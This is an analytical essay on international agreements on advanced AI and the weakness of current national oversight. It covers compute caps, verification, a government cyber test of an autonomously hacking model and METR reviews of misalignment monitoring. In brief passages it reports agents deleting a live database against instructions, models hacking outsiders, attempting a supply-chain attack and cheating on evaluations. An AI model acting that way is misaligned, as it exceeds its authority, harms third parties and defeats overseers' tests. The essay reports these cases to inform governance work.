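# Prospects for international coordination on advanced AI, and why national institutions are not yet a model for it

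## What an agreement on advanced AI would have to do

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the stronger ones that developers expect to follow. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering biology questions, whereas most earlier systems did one job. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit patterns in a very large body of data, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. This takes compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models. Researchers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. By early 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

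Few organisations can afford to be frontier developers, the companies or state programmes that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of the known ones are in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or in China, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a combined index of capabilities, finds that every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Other measures show a closer contest. *Inside the AI Index* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, puts the leading American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, with the Chinese count doubling in a year. On any of these measures, an agreement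 that left out either country would miss much of frontier AI development.

### Risks that cross borders

The case for an agreement rests on dangers that a government cannot keep out by regulating its own companies. Misuse is the clearest example. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-associated hackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users in any country can try to remove the safeguards.

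Accidents are harms that nobody intended. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a mainly Chinese writing group, describes how an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes. The damage stayed within one firm, but a similar fault in software that runs a port or a payment system could affect other countries within hours.

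Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think it could plausibly result in human extinction, and their draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* aims above all to prevent that. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt. They also list military instability among the risks, because a state that expects a rival's AI to undermine its deterrent has a reason to strike first. The World Internet Conference report acknowledges the importance of military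 uses but leaves them out of its scope.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that one country's rules may fail to protect even that country, because people can use a model from another country and misuse and accidents can cause harm across borders. Competition makes this worse because a government that expects large strategic gains from AI has a reason to regulate lightly. Fauchet (2026) makes the same point about companies in an opinion article, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*: "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." The argument that national rules may fail is strongest where a single failure abroad could do damage that no defence at home would stop. It does not cover every harm. For example, banks and telephone companies can do a good deal against fraud with cloned voices, whoever made the model.

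### Forms of cooperation

Cooperation can require almost nothing of states or a great deal. The least demanding form is a declaration, a public statement of shared principles with no legal force. After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, for example, governments declared that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. A dialogue is a series of meetings between officials, such as those between the United States and China, that commits the two sides only to talk. In a technical network, specialists from several governments compare methods and run tests together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is one such network for testing institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models.

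Mutual recognition requires more of a government, because it must accept another country's test or certificate in place of its own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, explains why advanced AI might need it. The most thorough tests require deep access to a model and high security clearance, and an institute might get both only for models from its own jurisdiction. Foreign governments would then have to accept its results or do without those tests.

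A binding treaty creates obligations under international law, whether between two states or nearly two hundred. Some treaties begin as framework conventions, in which states agree on aims and procedures and leave the detailed duties to later protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention. An international agency is a permanent body with its own staff, and the powers that members give their agencies vary widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses evidence, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

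This ordering reflects how much freedom a state gives up, but it is a poor guide to how much danger an agreement removes. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, yet *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) points out that it required no emissions cuts. The parties committed themselves to research first.

### The working parts of an agreement

Fauchet asks the practical questions that any limit on AI raises: what exactly the limit is, how to measure and enforce it, and who monitors compliance. Suppose two states, Aldia and Berun, agree that no developer on their territory will train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, the figure that the European Union's AI Act uses to mark models with "systemic risk". Aldia's developers are some months ahead of Berun's.

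Both governments must expect to gain by joining. Aldia would give up the chance to extend its lead, and Berun the chance to overtake. Each will do so only if it fears an unrestrained rival more than it values its own next model. They would also want other states to sign. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a halt by the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next contender arrived. To bring other states in, Aldia and Berun could offer access to computing facilities for permitted uses, or use sanctions and export controls (limits on foreign sales of goods such as advanced AI chips).

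The limit needs a definition that both sides interpret the same way. A threshold is a stated level of compute, capability or another measure at which a duty or limit begins. The World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed figure, which suits a survey of a fast-changing field. Inspectors from Aldia and Berun would need a measure they could count separately and get the same result, which makes compute attractive.

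A numerical threshold can still be ambiguous. Suppose a company in Berun trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then uses as many again to refine it. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only the initial training or the later refinement too, so it is unclear whether the company has broken the agreement. The question matters more than it used to because, according to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

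Aldia and Berun would also have to tell each other things that governments and companies usually keep to themselves, such as where the large data centres are, which training runs are under way and what has gone wrong. They would want an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. Many governments would have little to share through it, because they can pass on only the incidents reported to them. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements.

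Neither side would take the other's word for all this, so the agreement would need verification, a way for each party to check that the other is keeping it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the rule that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. For Aldia, this means stopping buyers in Berun from acquiring chips secretly, finding any chips they already hide, and making sure that registered data centres do not carry out forbidden runs alongside their permitted work. All of this gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because more people can then break the agreement and inspectors have smaller sites to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of required compute at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

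Suppose the checks succeed, and Aldia learns that a company in Berun has begun a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations with its government's approval. This is a breakout, a secret or open advance by one party beyond what the agreement allows. Aldia can protest, impose sanctions, cut off supplies of chips or resume its own training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also let states escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. How well these responses work depends on the response window, the time in which a party can still answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Finke hopes for, but does not count on, a stronger arrangement in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key.

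The terms will need revising even if everybody keeps to them, because better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can do. A cap on compute therefore differs from a pause, which is an agreed halt to making models more capable, during which safety research may continue. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, two years after signing, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁵ at the start. Aldia and Berun could lower the threshold every year, and could also restrict research into better methods. Scher and colleagues propose such restrictions but concede that they are controversial.

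Finke is more concerned with when development has become safe enough to loosen the limit. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey contains specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for loosening the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier, citing extraordinary events, with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre. The US–Soviet arms treaty START required six months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size and guns of warships, required two years. A short notice period makes it easier for a nervous government to sign, but it would also give Aldia only four months' warning of Berun's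 departure, which is not much if Berun already has data centres ready.

### Which parts of national oversight survive the move

Within one country, institutions can take responsibility for most of these parts. If Aldia's legislature set the same limit for Aldia alone, a regulator could order a company to open its records, a court could fine it, and the police could seize its machines if it refused. They could do this even if the company disliked the rule or distrusted the regulator. Aldia and Berun have no legislature, court or police force above them. Each has consented to the agreement, and each can withdraw if it contains a withdrawal clause, as many treaties do.

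National institutions would still have plenty to do. If a company in Berun breaks the limit against its government's wishes, Berun's regulator can deal with it as it would without a treaty. The difficulty starts when the government runs the forbidden project or protects the company that does. A national institution is backed by its government's courts and police, but states have no such authority above them, so it is an open question which parts of national oversight would work between states.

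One view is that international agreements depend on national oversight, because a state must be able to test models and gather reports at home before it can make commitments to other states. Several states have already begun to build this capacity. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that builds on national oversight. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of national testing institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

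The opposing answer is that national oversight works only because of powers that no international body has. Finke's analysis supports this, although Finke favours an agreement. Finke reasons that if no signatory can halt another's development, only minor material factors bind the great powers, and the main reason to comply is that a violation would damage a state's reputation. Fauchet finds encouragement in the record of nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation accounts for at least part of that restraint, and a nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a training run.

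National institutions and an international network of institutes differ in their power to enforce a pause. In Aldia, a company that resists an order to stop training is taken to court. If the network sent the same order to a company in Berun, only Berun's government could enforce it, and that government might itself want the model.

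## How national oversight works and what it depends on

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that can break into a well-defended test network without human help. By then a British government institute had tested the model, and OpenAI was subject to a California safety law and had signed a list of promises at the White House. This oversight depended partly on law and partly on goodwill, and each step required something that a foreign government might not have.

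### What is law and what is voluntary

American federal oversight of frontier developers is mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing institute, is part of NIST, the national standards agency. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the commerce secretary asked CAISI in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help companies write voluntary standards. That brief gives CAISI no power to require access to a model or delay its release.

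On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The signatories promised independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026) summarises the terms more critically in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

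The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that exceed a compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also report critical safety incidents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. SB 53 does not require outside testing or official approval of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will impose similar duties, with a shorter deadline for incident reports and a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator.

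A company can change a framework it wrote itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and that the separate framework it wrote for compliance contains nothing binding about models it uses only internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed.

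The state laws may not last. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a draft federal bill from Anthropic, which had leaked by October 2026, would have overridden significant parts of them. Mowshowitz thought the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would override.

Britain has a strong testing institute with no AI law behind it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the science ministry. Its mission, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, put its funding at over £100 million, against $10 million for the American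 institute that year. In 2024 the Labour Party won an election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies making the most advanced models, but more than two years later Parliament had passed no such law. CFG saw a trade-off, because binding rules might stop companies from backing out of their promises but might also damage the working relationships that gave the institute its access.

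China has more binding rules than either country, but they deal mostly with other dangers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. In practice, this registration works like a licence. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require providers to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. A national standard describes how to test a service, partly with banks of questions that the model must answer acceptably or refuse. Most of the risks it lists concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy. It barely covers hacking and loss of control, though a non-binding 2025 governance framework does discuss loss of control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the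 public in China, including the internal models that matter most for a pause.

China's nearest equivalent to a testing institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025. It links existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and has no regulatory powers. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. On paper, then, both the Chinese and US governments rely on developers' promises to address the dangers that an international agreement would cover.

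### Testing before release

Oversight of a model starts when someone outside the company gets to use it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI let AISI test a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November. No British law required this. AISI describes its collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, and has agreed partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Some companies told CFG that they chose the British institute because it did the best work. They presumably also want to stay on good terms with a government that could regulate them later.

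OpenAI gave AISI access to the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, so that the institute could measure what the model was able to do without them. This took more than goodwill, because a model without those safeguards is a commercial secret and something close to a weapon. A developer will share it only with a tester it trusts to guard it, and the developer's government would have to be comfortable with that tester too.

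The evaluation took place on Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network for practice attacks. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute's earlier ranges had each contained a planted weak path for a model to find. This time, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), the institute wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit a way in that nobody had planted.

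GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time only in April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected the new range "to hold for a lot longer".

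The attack was easier because no security team was watching the test network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that someone with the public version could use it to break into a real company's network. That seems right. Even so, the British government learned a great deal from four days of access, and it could not have learned this by reading OpenAI's publicity.

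### The developer's response and the release

At this stage, the developer decides whether and how to act on a finding. OpenAI defines its own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets it if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also meets it if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. While preparing the first Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the model reaching this level and that it had expanded the testing of its safeguards and security controls. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch.

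AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after that launch, and said they supported OpenAI's rating of both models. OpenAI may well have had the findings privately before then. Confirmation from a government body is useful because a company has a motive to understate how dangerous its product is. But OpenAI had written the threshold, chosen the safeguards and set the release date. AISI had no legal power to delay the release, and SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a report but not to get permission. The British government directed its public advice to potential victims, with the NCSC telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

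A Chinese company must register a chatbot before launching it in China. China has the firmest control over release of any country, and it uses that control mainly to restrict the content a model may produce.

### A private evaluator inside Anthropic

Tests of a nearly finished model reveal little about what happens inside a company, which may use its newest models for months before releasing them. In the United States, private evaluators have begun to examine this internal use. The most prominent is METR, a non-profit that assesses the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that built them.

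In August 2026 Anthropic published its own account of such dangers, the *Risk Report*. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. It also argues that undetected misalignment that is severe and runs through a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls will probably limit the damage if some harmful behaviour does occur. Checking these claims requires information about how Anthropic trains, uses and monitors its models, which companies guard.

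In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

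The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator, journalist or foreign government with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

Even this review depended on Anthropic's restraint, because the company could redact any part of it or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The terms have since improved. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks, and that it would have no veto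 over publication.

With better access, METR reached a sharper finding. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic had kept the right to redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep back details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them, but outsiders have to take much of the rest on trust.

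In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders cannot tell how much METR's work contributed to that decision. Still, this is about the best result that can be expected from voluntary oversight, and it depended on Anthropic giving critics access and not punishing them for what they wrote.

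### Incidents and penalties

After a model is released, the authorities need to know what goes wrong. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The state cannot see a company's logs, so it relies on the company to notice the incident, classify it correctly and report it. The law's whistleblower protections help a little, since an employee who fears a cover-up can go to the authorities.

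The first account of an incident usually comes from someone with an interest in how it looks. Calvin's list, as reported by Mowshowitz, includes a letter to Congress about incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and saw no evidence of "misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other matters the company disclosed about itself, including a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. A company willing to publish that is probably not hiding everything, but outsiders can't tell what share of such cases it publishes.

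Government testers also have accidents. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, and tightened the security of its tests. AISI deserves credit for the disclosure, but the episode also gives developers a sound reason to be selective about who receives a model with its safeguards off.

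If a company breaks SB 53, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. That is a trivial sum for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The penalty matters mainly because the courts that enforce it have power over the place where the company keeps its offices, staff and bank accounts. Frontier developers also have other business with American governments and would usually rather not fight them in public. This does not always prevent conflict. Amodei counts a clash with the Department of War among the things that hurt Anthropic most in the past year.

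### What a foreign government lacks

Britain's test of an American model was already international, and it went smoothly because the two governments are close allies and OpenAI was willing. Suppose instead that Berun's institute asked a company in Aldia, a rival state, for its unreleased model with the safeguards off, and that the model could break into hardened networks for a few hundred dollars each time. The company would have strong reasons to refuse, and Aldia's government would probably forbid it to agree.

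The first condition to fail is therefore that overseers can be trusted with secrets. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, warned that information about a model's capabilities is often commercially sensitive and can affect national security, which makes even friendly institutes cautious about sharing it. Anthropic made redactions at METR because it wanted to keep information from other developers, and some of those developers are likely to be based in a rival government's country. Anthropic would most want to withhold from such a government the evidence that would best reassure it about the company's pace of progress.

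A developer that wants good relations with its own government also has a motive to turn a rival government away. According to NIST, CAISI works with foreign institutes partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so an American company would be unlikely to win favour in Washington by letting Chinese officials into its laboratory.

Jurisdiction works better across borders, because any government can set conditions for products sold on its own territory, whoever made them, as the European Union does in its AI Act. Berun could demand test results before an Aldian company's model went on sale in Berun, and fine the company's local branch. But Berun would have no such leverage over a model that the company keeps for its own research, or one that Aldia's army builds for itself. An agreement on a pause would most need to cover those cases.

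Courts are the hardest part of national oversight to replace internationally. California can sue OpenAI in its own courts because the company operates there, but a court in one country has no such jurisdiction over a laboratory that operates only in another. Likewise, a company must report incidents to its own country's authorities, who then decide whether to tell other governments.

A government needs no permission to study a foreign model whose weights are published. AISI tested two such models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. But this testing can begin only when anyone else can get a copy too, so it comes too late to prevent the release. The government also learns nothing from such tests about any stronger models the developer has kept back.

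### Weaknesses at home

A sceptic could fairly object that nobody has yet shown that national oversight works even within a country. The argument so far assumes that it works well there and loses its force only at the border. AISI dates from 2023, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect, and the White House accord is two months old. When CFG compared the first institutes in 2024, only the European Union's AI Office had regulatory powers. On this view, most of what diplomats could copy is still at the pilot stage.

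The science is also young. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has gone beyond what an auditor could verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. AISI's experience supports this worry. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first Astra models to attempt it succeeded.

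Inexperience and borders are different weaknesses and need different remedies. Time and legislation could fix much of the first. Congress could give CAISI the right to test every frontier model before release, Parliament could pass the bill that Labour promised, and evaluators could find better measures. But even a mature American regulator would have no authority over a laboratory in Shanghai. The sceptic's point therefore leaves the problem of borders in place, though it weakens the case for treating borders as the only problem. An international body that copied the oversight GPT-6.2 Astra received would get a good test and a published warning, but no power to stop a release, because no such power existed at the national level.

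The companies have sometimes slowed development voluntarily. Cotra notes that after the misalignment incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But neither SB 53 nor the White House accord gives a government the power to make them continue the slowdown.

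## The race between American and Chinese developers

When Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A company or country can slow down without losing its lead only if its rivals are far enough behind. The gap between American and Chinese models therefore partly determines how long a pause either government would accept.

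### How far behind Chinese models are

The newest scores show a wide American lead. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many tests into one index. On 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the index's top ten places, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model scored 47. The gap was 18 points, up from 4 in January.

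Part of the change comes from the index, which Artificial Analysis revised in late October. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) explains that the new version added real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had ranked fourth in the world under the old version and dropped sharply under the new one. But the revision cannot explain why the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

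Until the autumn, most measures had shown China closing the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap shrank from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. CAISI, a US government body, disagreed, judging DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind and the gap to be widening. The Decoder points out that independent measures showed a steady gap and that CAISI probably has its own agenda. By late November, Ahmed (2026) put the lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

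These figures come from different tests, and the lag also depends on when it is measured, since it shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows again with the next American release. Most of the 2026 estimates fall between four and nine months, and the latest evidence suggests the upper end of that range.

Chinese developers also have far less money and compute. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures exclude state money, which plays a larger part in China, so the ratio of total investment is probably lower than 23 to one. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that one leading American developer has compute equivalent to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has.

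Chinese developers have made up for some of this through efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Six months later, DeepSeek-V3.1 got almost the same score on Epoch's index with about a hundredth of the training compute. A follower can train more efficiently because it knows which methods worked and can learn from the leader's published models. By December 2026, this efficiency no longer showed in prices. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08.

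### Models that anyone can download

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. Moonshot announced the largest so far, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

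Because of these models, an American lead gives only temporary protection. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in November 2026. If the July pattern held, a model with similar cyber skills would be free to download by the middle of 2027 or a little later. If the gap is now widening, that would happen some months later still.

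An agreement would have to address the publication of model weights, and a ban on publishing powerful models would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones. American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own machines, while Chinese companies use open weights to win users abroad whom they might not reach otherwise.

### Companies and governments

American developers compete with one another for customers, investors and researchers, while the American and Chinese governments compete for military and economic power. Each contest helps justify the other. Executives cite China to explain why they cannot slow down much, and officials cite it to explain why they should not force companies to do so. President Trump summarised the official view in September when he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that keeping American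 labs ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). American companies then race with their government's approval, and the Chinese government can point to the result when it tells its own companies to catch up.

The December scores suggest that American companies have more to fear from each other than from Chinese ones. OpenAI's and Google's best models both scored 62, three points behind Anthropic's, while the best Chinese model was 18 points behind Anthropic's. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI or Google would almost certainly overtake it before any Chinese company did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to have this contest in mind when he slowed some of the company's development in September and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure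 should justify recklessness."

Congress could restrain all three American companies at once without China's agreement, so none would lose ground to the others. Chinese developers would take some months to catch up. Competition with China is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone for years. It is often also used as a reason not to slow down at all, but a lead of some months leaves room for a short slowdown.

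### Chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

The US government's main tool in its contest with China is export controls. The first broad rules took effect in October 2022 and covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said their purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The bureau tightened the rules in 2023.

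The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, went much further than earlier export controls. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and it added a control on exporting the weights of certain closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, leaving exporters unsure which parts still applied.

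In January 2026 the government loosened the rules for China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse licences to sell these chips to China, but it now decides case by case. A seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders and that it will ship less than half as much of a product to China and Macau as to American customers. An independent American laboratory must check samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

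Chinese companies placed few orders. Bessent said in November that they were trying to build their own supply of chips and were "probably many years behind". Some had also found other ways to get American chips. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Renting chips was simpler. Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that critics in Congress complained that the rules stopped chips from entering China but let Chinese companies use chips in South-East Asian data centres over the internet.

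The government acted on this in mid-November, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule.

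Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's measure of a chip's computing power. The January rule opened sales to China only for chips below 21,000 units. About 570 chips just under that limit would reach the threshold, which is very few for a frontier developer. Linked data centres count together, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception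 for American companies operating there.

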